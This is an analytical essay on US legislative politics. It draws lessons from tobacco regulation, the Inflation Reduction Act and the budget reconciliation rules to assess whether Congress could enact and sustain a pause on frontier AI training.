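Cigarette companies had plenty of money but, unlike the NRA, no mass membership that would vote to protect them. Until the mid-1990s they also had allies in both parties. In January 1964, the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, reported that smoking causes lung cancer, but Congress did not give a federal agency broad power over cigarettes until June 2009. This delay suggests that party division was not the main obstacle to restraining the industry.

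### How partisan tobacco was

Democrats controlled the House for most of those years, and the tobacco industry donated generously to them. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Studies Find Record Tobacco Industry Giving to Congress* (1996) lists the five House members from outside the tobacco states who took the most tobacco money between 1986 and 1995. All five were Democrats, including Richard Gephardt, the party's leader in the House, and John Dingell, who had chaired the committee that oversees the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the Senate, the top recipients from tobacco states included Wendell Ford, a Kentucky Democrat, and Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican.

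The giving changed after Republicans won Congress in November 1994 and President Clinton proposed in August 1995 that the FDA restrict the marketing of cigarettes to children. The table combines figures from that report, the Los Angeles Times' *Office Seekers Pull In Record $1.6 Billion* and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Company Political Action Committee (PAC) Contributions to Federal Candidates*.

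| Years | Donations counted | Share to Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Tobacco PACs | 47% |
| 1995–96 | Philip Morris, all types | 78% |
| 2005–06 | Tobacco PACs, to candidates | 76% |
| 2009–10 | Tobacco PACs, to candidates | 72% |
| 2015–16 | Tobacco PACs, to candidates | 86% |
| 2019–20 | Tobacco PACs, to candidates | 74% |

Matthew Myers, a lawyer for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, complained in 1996 that the industry had chosen to turn a fairly nonpartisan issue into a partisan one. But donors in general moved toward the Republicans once the party controlled Congress, so the tobacco companies may only have been giving to whoever was in power. The later figures fit Myers's view better, because Republicans got 72 percent of the industry's donations in 2009–10, when Democrats controlled both chambers.

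Votes in Congress had also split along party lines by then. *Where there's smoke there's money* (2004) examined how 527 members voted on 49 tobacco bills between 1997 and 2000. Republicans sided with the industry 73 percent of the time and Democrats 23 percent. That 50-point gap is wider than the 42-point gap in Bouton and colleagues' study of gun votes, although the two sets of bills are too different for an exact comparison. Tobacco differed from guns mainly in that Republicans who voted against the industry had no organized smokers to fear in the next primary, and more than a quarter of Republican votes went against it.

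Researchers disagree about how much the donations mattered. In the same study, members who took more tobacco money voted with the industry more often, even after controlling for party, state and tobacco farming, and the link was stronger among Democrats. Wright (2004), in *Campaign Contributions and Congressional Voting on Tobacco Policy, 1980–2000*, found that members' general attitudes to business and regulation explained the industry's success better than its money did. Donations seemed to influence votes only on farm issues. Both results could be true if companies gave most to members who already disliked regulation. In that case, an AI company's donations would matter less than whether those members see a pause as another burden on business.

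### Cities, courts and company files

Congress at first responded mildly to the Surgeon General's report. It required a warning on cigarette packs in 1965 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. Tobacco companies kept denying that scientists agreed about the danger. The warning even helped them in court, where they argued that smokers had known the risk and accepted it.

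Cities and states did more, and from the 1970s they began to restrict smoking in workplaces and restaurants, often to protect nonsmokers who worked there. California's voters raised the cigarette tax in 1988 to pay for an antismoking program. Massachusetts, Arizona and several other states also used ballot initiatives for this, according to *State tobacco control expenditures and tax paid cigarette sales*. Campaigners using initiatives did not have to win over legislators. When California extended its workplace rules to bars in 1998, the industry tried nine times to delay or repeal the change, and failed. It had more success elsewhere in persuading state legislatures to forbid strict local rules.

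Smokers who sued the tobacco companies almost always lost, because jurors thought the smokers had chosen to smoke. In 1994, Mississippi's attorney general, the Democrat Mike Moore, sued for the money the state had spent treating poor smokers. The companies could not use the same defense against him, because the plaintiff was the state and not a smoker. *A Complex Achievement* describes how this litigation moved attention from the smoker's responsibility to the company's. Attorneys general of both parties brought similar suits, and in March 1996 the Liggett Group became the first tobacco company to agree to pay damages, Mother Jones (1996) reported.

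Lawsuits and leaks also exposed the companies' internal files. The files showed that executives had known for decades that nicotine was addictive and that cigarettes caused disease, and that their staff had studied how to attract teenagers. In June 1998, Joan Claybrook, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, cited papers from Minnesota's suit and from a case about the cartoon character Joe Camel when she urged the Senate to act. After the files came out, senators who defended the industry by talking about farmers and adult choice risked seeming to protect companies that had lied about a product they marketed to children.

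Republican leaders felt that risk. Time reported that Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, remembered how Democrats had humiliated Bob Dole, the 1996 Republican presidential nominee, for suggesting that smoking might not be addictive. For a while Lott thought a tobacco deal might be his "least worst option".

### Defeats in the Senate and the Supreme Court

In June 1997, the tobacco companies and the state attorneys general agreed on a national settlement that Congress would have to enact. Senator John McCain's version raised the cost to the industry, added $1.10 to the price of a pack, and confirmed the FDA's authority over tobacco. The Commerce Committee approved it 19 to 1 in April 1998. The companies then withdrew from the deal and ran a large advertising campaign that presented the bill as a tax increase.

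On 17 June, the Senate voted 57 to 42 to end debate, three votes short. Forty-three Democrats and 14 Republicans voted yes, and 40 Republicans and two Democrats voted no, according to World Socialist Web Site (1998). The two Democrats, Ford and Charles Robb of Virginia, were both from tobacco states. Senator Phil Gramm, a Texas Republican, said the tax would fall on blue-collar smokers rather than on the companies, according to California Healthline's *TOBACCO*. Some Democrats shared that worry, since 13 had helped defeat a higher tax of $1.50, California Healthline reported. The Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill* also cites regional disputes and the Senate's rules as causes of the bill's defeat.

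Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Combination Of Tobacco Money And Pro-Tobacco Votes Could Prove Damaging* reported that the bill's opponents had accepted an average of $34,083 from the industry since 1987, and its supporters $8,108. Most opponents were Republicans, who received more tobacco money anyway, so the difference is weak evidence on whether donations changed the result. Democrats immediately began using the defeat in their midterm campaigns. Sponsors of an AI bill are likely to face the same temptation to campaign on a defeat, and a party that benefits from losing a vote has less reason to accept a smaller bill that could pass.

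The attorneys general went ahead without Congress. In November 1998, 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest cigarette companies. The companies expected to pay about $206 billion by 2025. They also agreed to give up billboards, cartoons and most brand sponsorship, dissolve three trade groups, and publish the documents from the litigation, as Tobacco Control Laws summarizes. In exchange, the states dropped their past and future claims for smokers' health costs.

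*Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* calls the settlement a much weaker version of the deal that had failed in the Senate. The states could not give the FDA new powers by contract, and the agreement did not require them to spend the money on preventing smoking. In 2015 they expected more than $25 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes and planned to spend 1.9 percent of it on tobacco control, according to *State-Specific Prevalence of Current Cigarette Smoking and Smokeless Tobacco Use Among Adults*.

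Clinton's FDA issued its tobacco restrictions in 1996 under an old law on drugs and medical devices. In March 2000, the Supreme Court threw them out by 5 to 4. The majority reasoned that if the law covered cigarettes, the FDA would have to ban them as unsafe, yet Congress had passed several tobacco laws on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. A president who tried to halt AI training under an existing statute could lose for similar reasons, especially if Congress had by then passed testing or reporting laws on the assumption that development would continue.

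### The law of 2009

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act gave the FDA the authority the Court had said it lacked. The House had passed a similar bill by 326 to 102 in 2008, but George W. Bush's administration threatened a veto. With Barack Obama in office, the Senate voted 67 to 30 to end debate, then passed the bill by 79 to 17 on 11 June 2009. The House agreed the next day by 307 to 97.

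According to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 207*, Republicans voted for the bill by 23 to 16 and Democrats by 54 to 1. Nine of the 17 opponents represented Kentucky, Tennessee, Georgia or the Carolinas. The only Democrat to vote no, Kay Hagan of North Carolina, led the opposition with her Republican colleague from the state, Richard Burr. North Carolina had 12,000 tobacco farms and 65,000 jobs in the industry, The Washington Times (2009) reported. Democrats and their allies held 59 seats, so at least eight Republicans must have helped end the debate. The bill needed both those Republican votes and a Democratic victory in the presidential election.

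The Act placed fewer demands on the industry than McCain's bill had. It included no large tax, and Philip Morris, the biggest cigarette company, supported it. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it because they thought restrictions on new products would protect Philip Morris's market share, according to Convenience Store News' *Senate Passes Bill for FDA to Regulate Tobacco*. The Act lets the FDA limit advertising, demand lists of ingredients and lower the nicotine in cigarettes. But the FDA may not ban cigarettes or require zero nicotine, according to the summary in Voteview's *Key Vote 111th Congress > Senate > Vote 207* (2009). A law on frontier AI with the same kind of support might give a new agency wide powers over testing but forbid it to order a halt.

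The Act has lasted, and in 2019 Trump signed another law, raising the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. But broad support did not get the Act passed quickly. Congress did least in the decades when the parties were least divided, because influential members of both protected the industry. The FDA's rules, the McCain bill and the Act all came after Democratic leaders had taken up the cause. The lawsuits and the documents came in the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the progress was due to the party, but there is no sign in this history that its involvement slowed tobacco control.

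### What brought smoking down

In the mid-1960s, 42 percent of American adults smoked. By 2025, 9 percent did, according to a federal survey reported by Fortune (2026). Fortune attributes the fall to higher taxes and prices, smoking bans, public education and the declining acceptability of smoking in public. Research reviews recommend largely the same measures. E-cigarettes have replaced some cigarette smoking, and about 7 percent of adults now use them.

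Most of that fall came before Congress gave the FDA its authority. *State and Sociodemographic Trends in US Cigarette Smoking With Future Projections* puts smoking at 23.2 percent in 2000, so well over half the decline since the mid-1960s had happened by then. The Master Settlement probably sped up the rest. The share of high school students who smoked fell from 36.4 percent in 1997 to 8.8 percent in 2017, according to Tamara Schlinger, a lawyer at the National Association of Attorneys General, which helps enforce the settlement. She credits it with raising prices and ending much of the advertising aimed at the young, but acknowledges that federal, state and local measures worked alongside it. Nobody can observe how many teenagers would have smoked without the settlement.

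Tobacco control measures brought benefits even when only partly adopted. Each smoker who quit was better off whether or not anyone else did, and each smoke-free restaurant protected its own staff. A partial pause on AI would achieve much less if one company could still train a system that nobody controls.

### Whether the same routes could stop AI development

Liability suits work best after people have been hurt. The attorneys general could add up decades of hospital costs, but a pause is meant to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Suits over harms that AI has already caused are easier to bring, and a bill that Hawley supports would make them easier still. They would push companies to be careful with the products they sell, but a company that expects enormous profits can treat damages as a cost, as the tobacco companies did when they raised prices to cover the settlement.

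A settlement could still contain terms that Congress would never pass. If several states had a strong case against the leading AI companies, they could demand outside inspections or a delay before each large training run in exchange for dropping it. Schlinger points out that federal law does not override the tobacco settlement, because it is a contract. The same protection would be useful for an AI settlement while Congress is considering whether to override state AI laws, though Congress could still block the claims before any company had settled. States would have to be careful about accepting annual payments tied to AI revenue, which would give them a reason to oppose a halt. State budgets already gain from continued smoking, because cigarette companies owe the states payments for as long as they sell cigarettes.

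Local rules are a poorer substitute for broader ones in AI than in tobacco control. A smoking ban in one city achieved its purpose there, but local bans on data centers, like those voters approved in November, can at most slow AI development.

Disclosure might do more, though probably not in the way it did for tobacco. Cigarette executives denied the danger, and their files showed that they had lied. The heads of several AI companies already say publicly that their technology could be catastrophic. Internal papers would be more damaging if they showed that a company had ignored its own safety staff before a particular accident, or had never intended to keep a promise to stop. Such evidence could persuade a reluctant senator to support mandatory testing, but he would still need a reason to support a halt.

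The closest thing to a pause in tobacco law is the 2009 Act's requirement that companies get FDA approval before selling any product introduced after February 2007, unless it is "substantially equivalent" to an older one. The Sanders–Casar bill would similarly leave existing AI systems on sale and require approval for new ones after its halt ended. Developers would presumably claim that each new model was much like the last, so the definition of equivalence would matter a great deal. The FDA did not extend its rules to e-cigarettes until 2016, when millions of people were already using them. A similar seven-year delay in regulating AI would span most of the history of the technology that worries pause campaigners.

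## Passing a polarized policy with one party's votes

Democrats needed Republican votes to get the 2009 tobacco law past a filibuster, but in August 2022 they passed the largest climate law in American history without any in either chamber. By then, the parties' voters were much further apart on global warming than in the 1990s. Democrats passed the law, the Inflation Reduction Act, through reconciliation, the budget procedure that avoids the filibuster. People who want the party to adopt the demand for a pause can cite the law as proof that a party can win on a polarized issue, but a halt on AI training would probably not qualify for reconciliation.

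### How the Inflation Reduction Act passed

Democrats won two Senate runoffs in Georgia in January 2021, which brought them to 50 seats and gave them a majority with Vice President Kamala Harris's vote. To pass a bill without Republicans, they needed all 50 senators. That August, both chambers adopted a budget plan that allowed about $3.5 trillion of spending on climate, child care, health care and much else. Joe Manchin, the West Virginia Democrat behind the failed background-check amendment, thought this was far too expensive. In October he blocked the plan's main climate measure, which would have paid utilities that switched quickly to clean power and fined those that did not. The House passed a smaller version, the Build Back Better Act, by 220 to 213 in November, with about $555 billion for climate and clean energy. In December, Manchin said on Fox News that he could not vote for it,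 and the Senate never passed it.

Manchin and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, kept negotiating in private. In mid-July 2022, Manchin cited inflation and refused to commit to any climate spending or tax increases. Less than two weeks later, the two men announced a deal. It dropped child care, paid leave and preschool but kept about $369 billion for climate and energy, two-thirds of what the House had passed. In return, Manchin got help for fossil fuels. For ten years, the government could not lease federal waters for wind power unless it had offered at least 60 million acres for oil and gas in the previous year. Party leaders also promised him a separate bill to speed up permits, including those for a gas pipeline in West Virginia. Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona, the other Democratic holdout, made them drop a tax increase on investment managers.

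The Senate passed the bill by 51 to 50 on 7 August, with Harris breaking the tie, and the House followed by 220 to 207 on 12 August. Most of the climate money came as tax credits for clean electricity, batteries, electric cars and similar products. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, projected that emissions in 2030 would be 32 to 42 percent below their 2005 level with the law, compared with 24 to 35 percent without it. That was a real improvement, but it fell short of President Joe Biden's target of at least 50 percent. Republicans repealed much of the law three years later.

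### What the party had ready

Schumer and Manchin could finish a law this large so quickly because Democrats had already designed most of it. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon had worked for years on a plan to replace more than 40 energy tax breaks with a few credits for any technology that cut emissions. A House committee on climate change had published a plan of more than 500 pages in June 2020. Former aides to Governor Jay Inslee of Washington, who ran for president on climate change in 2019, had founded a group that turned his proposals into material for Congress.

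Donors had paid for much of this work, often with few early results. Tom Steyer, a former hedge fund manager, spent about $74 million on the 2014 midterms, and Republicans won the Senate anyway. Climate donors and staff still had a reason to continue, because they could expect Democrats to control Congress again eventually and to want a climate bill when they did.

Pause campaigners have much less policy work already done. Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within weeks, and nobody has spent years working out how a federal inspector would detect a forbidden training run. A party that adopted the cause in 2027 could assign staff to these questions and have a usable bill by 2029. Campaigners could also pay for the work themselves and offer the result to both parties, though a party's committee staff would know better which version could pass.

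The outcome depended on the Senate margin as well as the party's long commitment. Democrats held only 50 seats, so any one of their senators could block a bill, and Manchin did so twice. If Democrats had lost one of the Georgia runoffs, their preparation would have produced no law in 2022.

### How reconciliation works

Congress first used reconciliation in 1980 and has used it in most years since, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022). The procedure has five main steps.

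1. The House and Senate adopt a budget resolution, which does not need the president's signature. It instructs particular committees to change spending or revenue by stated amounts.
2. Those committees write provisions within their own areas, and the budget committees combine them into one bill.
3. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on the chamber's rules, hears both parties' arguments about which provisions are out of order. Staff call this review the "Byrd bath".
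4. The Senate debates the bill for at most 20 hours and votes on amendments. Any senator may object to a provision that breaks the rules. If the presiding officer agrees, the Senate drops that provision and keeps the rest, unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule.
5. A simple majority passes the bill in each chamber, and the president signs or vetoes it.

The main restriction is the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, who complained in the 1980s that a single reconciliation bill contained 122 items that did not belong in it. According to a Congressional Research Service report, a provision fails three of the rule's six tests if, respectively, it has no effect on spending or revenue, it falls outside the responsible committee's jurisdiction, or it would add to deficits after the years the bill covers and the committee does not offset the cost. Of two others, one concerns committees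 that miss their budget targets and the other concerns changes to Social Security.

The remaining test, which causes the most trouble, bars a provision whose budget effects are "merely incidental" to its other effects. The parliamentarian weighs the two against each other, so a provision can involve a great deal of money and still fail. In 2015, Republicans wanted to repeal the part of the Affordable Care Act that required most Americans to have health insurance. Repealing it along with a similar requirement for employers would have saved the government about $147 billion over ten years. The parliamentarian advised against repealing the individual requirement because its main purpose was to change the behavior of about 270 million people. She did allow Republicans to keep the requirement and cut the penalty for ignoring it to zero, which had much the same practical effect.

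The Inflation Reduction Act went through the same review. Democrats wanted to cap what patients paid for insulin at $35 a month. The cap could stay for people on Medicare, whose bills the government pays, but the parliamentarian advised against extending it to private insurance. Democrats left the wider cap in the bill and asked the Senate to waive the rule. They needed 60 votes and got 57, including seven from Republicans, so the cap for private insurers failed even though it was popular.

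### What an AI law could contain

Congress came closest to testing the Byrd rule on AI regulation in 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year ban on states enforcing most AI laws into a reconciliation bill. In *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, the law professor Weil (2025) compared the ban with two proposals that the parliamentarian had rejected in 2021, a higher minimum wage and legal status for some undocumented immigrants. Both would have affected the federal budget far more directly than the ban. Weil also dismissed the argument that the ban was a necessary condition of the bill's $500 million for the Commerce Department's own computer systems.

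Senate Republicans then rewrote the ban as a condition for states to receive federal broadband money. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) explains that this made the parliamentarian more likely to approve it. She did, but soon reopened her review because the wording seemed to also put states' shares of an existing $42 billion program at risk. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported that she finally allowed the condition only on $500 million of new money. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

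*Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) argued that the revised text had another problem because it seemed to let private companies sue to stop states from enforcing AI laws. The paper argued that a state's promise not to enforce those laws could be a condition of a grant, but a right for someone outside the grant agreement could not. Sponsors of AI safety rules would face the same limit if they wanted to let citizens sue a company that broke the conditions of a federal subsidy.

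No parliamentarian appears to have ruled on a ban on training AI systems, and no published legal analysis seems to address one. The table is therefore an inference from these cases and the working principles in the R Street Institute's *Limits of Budget Reconciliation Under the Byrd Rule's "Merely Incidental" Test*.

| Possible provision | Likely to be allowed? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on data centers or computing power | Yes, if it raises substantial money | It directly affects revenue |
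| Money for an existing office that tests AI models | Yes | It is direct spending |
| Safety testing as a condition of a federal grant or tax credit | Yes | Companies can decline the money |
| New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Doubtful | It creates a new structure rather than adjusting an old one |
| Ban on training above 10²⁵ operations | No | It is a command to private companies |
| Prison terms for violations | No | Criminal law is rarely budgetary |

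Campaigners might hope to get around the rule with a tax so high that nobody would train a large model, but such a tax would raise no money, and its sponsors would lose their best argument that it belonged in a budget bill. Suppose Congress charged $1 for every 10¹⁸ operations used in training. A run of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the Sanders–Casar threshold, would cost an extra $100 million. If companies still carried out 20 such runs a year, the tax would bring in $2 billion annually. At $100 per 10¹⁸ operations, each run would cost an extra $10 billion, and the tax would raise nothing if no company was willing to pay. The tax would also apply to very few companies, and the R Street Institute warns that narrow targets are harder to defend.

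The Inflation Reduction Act includes a tax that Congress did not expect anyone to pay. The act lets Medicare negotiate the prices of some drugs, and a company that refuses can face a tax that rises to 95 percent of its revenue from the drug, with the tax itself included in that total. Congress's tax estimators expected it to raise no money, because companies would negotiate or withdraw from the federal programs. But the tax enforced a provision that saved Medicare billions of dollars, and a prohibitive tax on AI training would not protect any comparable saving. Copying an earlier law is also risky because, as the R Street Institute points out, language in an old bill is weak evidence of what is allowed if no senator challenged it.

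A moderate tax would have a better chance, and a later majority could raise it. The parliamentarian generally treats a change to an existing rate as more budgetary than a new policy. Congress could also attach conditions to tax breaks. For example, it could deny bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct the whole cost of equipment immediately, to any company that trained a large model without federal approval. But companies could give up the tax break. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that Senator Mark Warner's proposal to deny bonus depreciation to AI data centers would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. That is about $3 billion a year for an industry whose largest companies have spent hundreds of billions on construction, so few would stop training to keep the deduction.

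The AI taxes that Democrats are discussing have aims other than a pause. Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee, has drafted a tax on data centers' gross revenue but has not set the rate, and Ruben Gallego has proposed 10 percent, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). In a white paper published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Wyden promises that his proposals "will not end data center development". He also describes the tax as a steady source of revenue, which would give the government some reason to want construction to continue.

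Democrats may write a reconciliation bill next year even though Trump would veto it. Faler reports in *Democrats weigh reconciliation bill, even if it's doomed* that Sanders and other progressives want one to show voters what the party stands for before the 2028 election. Representative Brendan Boyle is considering a similar plan for the party's economic agenda, according to Political Wire's *Top Democrat Plans to Dare Trump to Veto Popular Bills* (2026). Representative Don Beyer of Virginia told Faler that he would rather solve problems than make political statements.

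Such a bill could still help pause campaigners. If Democrats included a tax on computing power and conditions on AI companies' tax breaks, they would have to defend both to the parliamentarian. Her advice would not set a formal precedent, but Democrats would learn which provisions to keep before they had a president who might sign them.

### Whether subsidies are easier to pass than bans

One objection to the comparison with climate policy is that the Inflation Reduction Act mostly pays people to do things, while a pause would stop them. The law's history supports this objection. In the autumn of 2021, Wyden and other Senate Democrats tried to add a price on carbon emissions to Build Back Better. Manchin opposed it, and Biden had promised not to raise taxes on people earning less than $400,000 a year. The Byrd rule was a smaller obstacle, because a carbon tax raises revenue directly. Relying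 only on their own votes, Democrats could not agree to charge most polluters for their emissions, so they dropped the carbon price, which many economists preferred, and kept the tax credits for clean energy.

A pause is more like the carbon price than the tax credits, and it is stricter, because a company can pay a carbon tax and keep operating but cannot pay its way out of a halt. The tax credits also offered something to states that produced fossil fuels, including money for carbon capture and hydrogen, which helped Manchin defend the law at home. A senator from a state with many data centers would have little to show voters in return for a pause. Sponsors could add grants for safety research or for workers who lost their jobs and pass them through reconciliation, but the halt itself would still need 60 votes.

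The law did impose costs on powerful companies, however. It set a 15 percent minimum tax on the profits of very large corporations and charged oil and gas facilities for some of their methane emissions. It also let Medicare negotiate some drug prices, which drug companies had helped prevent since 2003. Democrats overcame the companies' opposition without any Republican votes. For pause campaigners, this is better evidence than the clean-energy credits, because it shows that Democrats can stay united against a rich industry when the policy is popular and saves the government money. But the first negotiations covered only ten drugs, and the companies could keep developing new ones.

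### The votes in the next Congress

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, including those of two senators who caucus with the party, according to *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026). In the House, the Minnesota recount has given Democrats a 260th seat, against the Republicans' 173, and the two Louisiana runoffs are due on 12 December, according to *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (Commander, 2026).

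The table shows how many Republicans would have to support a pause at each step if every member voted. The third column assumes that all Democrats are in favor, as they were on the Inflation Reduction Act. The last column assumes that about 17 percent of Democrats in each chamber vote no, the same share of House Democrats that opposed the Waxman–Markey climate bill in 2009. That would leave 215 Democratic votes for a pause in the House and 46 in the Senate.

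| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if Democrats are united | Republicans needed if Democrats split as in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 | 3 |
| End a Senate filibuster on an ordinary bill | 60 | 4 | 14 |
| Pass the Senate by reconciliation, or after ending the filibuster | 51 | 0 | 5 |
| The same, with a Democratic vice president to break ties | 50 | 0 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 30 | 75 |
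| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 | 21 |

The reconciliation figures would apply only if the parliamentarian allowed the pause into the bill or the Senate overruled her. If she advised against it and Democrats asked for a waiver, they would again need 60 votes, including at least four from Republicans.

While Trump is president, a pause would need enough votes to override a veto. He recently wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", MeriTalk reports. Even a united Democratic Party would need 11 of the 44 Republican senators and about one in six House Republicans (30, or 28 if Democrats win both Louisiana runoffs). Some Democrats hope for veto-proof majorities on other issues. Richard Neal, who will chair the House's tax committee, told Faler that Congress might be able to repeal some of Trump's tariffs this way. But many Republicans disliked tariffs long before Trump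 adopted them, and few have ever called for a halt on AI.

Milder AI measures have a better chance of passing than a pause. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) argues that Democrats could find the few Republican senators they need to pass a bill reducing data centers' tax breaks, because Josh Hawley and Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, have introduced their own bills. Democrats also plan bills on electricity costs, independent safety assessments and companies' liability for harm, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress*. Trump could sign some of these without abandoning his support for faster development.

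From January 2029, a Democratic president could sign a pause, and the number of Republican votes needed would depend mainly on the filibuster. If Democrats still held 56 Senate seats after the 2028 elections and all supported a pause, they would need four Republicans to pass an ordinary bill. With 53 seats they would need seven, and with 50 they would need ten. If they ended the filibuster, they would need no Republicans in any of these cases, because even with 50 seats their vice president could break a tie.

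Overruling the parliamentarian would be no easier. Weil describes how the presiding officer could ignore her advice and a simple majority could then defeat an appeal. John Thune, the Republican leader, called this "totally akin to killing the filibuster" when members of his own party considered it for border security and taxes. A Democrat who objects to ending the filibuster would probably object to overruling her too.

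In January 2022, 48 of the 50 Democratic senators voted to weaken the filibuster for a voting rights bill. Manchin and Sinema refused, and both have since left the Senate. But the new majority includes seven newly elected Democrats from states Trump carried in 2024: Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. If all seven refused to change the rules for a pause, the remaining 49 Democrats would be one vote short, even with a Democratic vice president to break a tie. Six of the seven will not face voters again until 2032, so if they react to elections as Democratic senators did on guns, 2029 would be a relatively good time to ask them. Campaigners would have to ask about the filibuster as well as the pause, because a senator who supports a pause but wants to keep the filibuster would leave the bill dependent on Republican votes.

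## What happens when the other party takes power

If Democrats ended the filibuster to pass a pause, Republicans could repeal the pause with a simple majority the next time they held the presidency and both chambers. Keeping the filibuster would protect the law better, but a president who opposed it could still decline to enforce it. How well a pause survived elections would depend partly on its legal form.

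### What it takes to undo a policy

| Form | What it takes to undo it | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | A president's signature | Biden's AI order of 2023 | Trump revoked it in under 15 months |
| Executive agreement | A president's notice to the other countries | Paris Agreement | The US left after four years, rejoined, and left again after almost five |
| Party-line statute on taxes and spending | A simple majority in both chambers and the president | Clean-energy credits of 2022 | Congress cut many of them short after three years |
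| Party-line statute that millions of people rely on | The same votes, which are harder to find | Affordable Care Act of 2010 | Most of it has survived |

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, hours after he took office. Neither decision required a vote in Congress. A Democratic president could revoke Trump's AI orders just as quickly in January 2029, but a halt imposed by executive order would last only until the next Republican president.

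The Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own targets for cutting emissions, was slightly harder to leave. Barack Obama joined it in 2016 without seeking Senate approval, and Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would withdraw. But no country could give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. The United States formally left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost, and Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and this time he had to wait only a year because the three-year period had passed. An international pause could require longer notice, but Trump stopped carrying out the Paris Agreement well before he formally left it.

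Republicans needed a new law to end the clean-energy credits, and they used reconciliation, the same process Democrats had used to create the credits. The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50 on 1 July 2025, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and the House passed it 218 to 214 two days later.

| Part of the 2022 law | After the 2025 budget law |
|---|---|
| Credits for buying electric cars | Ended in September 2025 |
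| Credits for home solar panels and insulation | Ended in December 2025 |
| Credits for new wind and solar farms | Available only if construction began by 4 July 2026 or the project is running by the end of 2027 |
| Credits for new nuclear, geothermal and battery projects | Kept in full for projects begun by the end of 2033, with limits on Chinese involvement |
| Credit for capturing carbon | Kept |
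| Charge on methane from oil and gas facilities | Postponed to 2034 |
| Medicare drug-price negotiation and the 15 percent minimum tax on large corporations | Kept, with more exemptions for some drugs |

Many people had expected the credits to be safer. Before the vote, Ragusa wrote in *Undoing Past Policies* that the 2022 law had a good chance of surviving because powerful companies stood to lose billions and many of the projects were in Republican districts. In 2024, 18 House Republicans had written to Speaker Mike Johnson asking him not to repeal the energy credits "prematurely". But only two House Republicans, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, voted against the final bill. Andrew Garbarino of New York, who had led the letter, voted for it.

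The bill those members voted on also extended Trump's 2017 tax cuts, and the money saved on clean energy credits helped pay for them. Republicans from states with wind and solar projects had more influence on the details. In May the House voted to require new projects to begin construction within 60 days. After Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, Chuck Grassley of Iowa and others pressed for more time, the Senate gave projects a year.

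The drug-price and minimum-tax provisions survived even though large companies disliked them. Repealing them would have cost the government money that Republicans wanted for tax cuts. A halt on AI training would lack that protection, since it would save the government no money.

The Affordable Care Act, which became law in March 2010 with no Republican votes, has been more durable. *Congress in Reverse*, by Ragusa and Birkhead, counts more than fifty symbolic votes against it by House Republicans. By 2017, about 20 million people had gained insurance. Republicans then held the presidency and both chambers, but three Republican senators joined the Democrats to defeat the last repeal bill by 51 to 49.

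Yet much of the original act is gone. Scheffler (2024) describes several of its most consequential provisions as "ghosts", which Congress or the courts repealed or scaled back, sometimes before they took effect and with little public attention. In 2017 Congress cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero, and two years later it repealed a tax on expensive employer health plans before the tax took effect. Both provisions imposed costs. Most of the provisions that gave people insurance survived, although the 2025 budget law tightened the rules for Medicaid. A pause would consist almost entirely of provisions that impose costs, like the two that Congress eliminated.

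Republicans probably couldn't use reconciliation to repeal a ban on training, for the same reason Democrats couldn't use it to pass one. But they could use it to cut the new department's budget or reduce fines to zero. A president could also decline to enforce the law. In April 2024, large majorities of both parties voted to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law the following January. Three days later, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he renewed that instruction for about a year while the company arranged a sale of its American business. The Sanders–Casar bill would give a hostile president another way to weaken the restrictions, because the head of the new department could raise the computing threshold every year.

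### What researchers have found about survival

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed all 2,059 federal programs created between 1971 and 2003. The University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that programs ended or changed more often when control of Congress passed from one party to the other. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, told the Niskanen Center that the three researchers estimated a program's chance of ending or changing at 4 to 5 percent in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between 60 and 66 percent of programs would get through the decade unchanged. But an opposition party would have much stronger reasons to attack a halt on one of the country's richest industries than to attack most federal programs, which are obscure.

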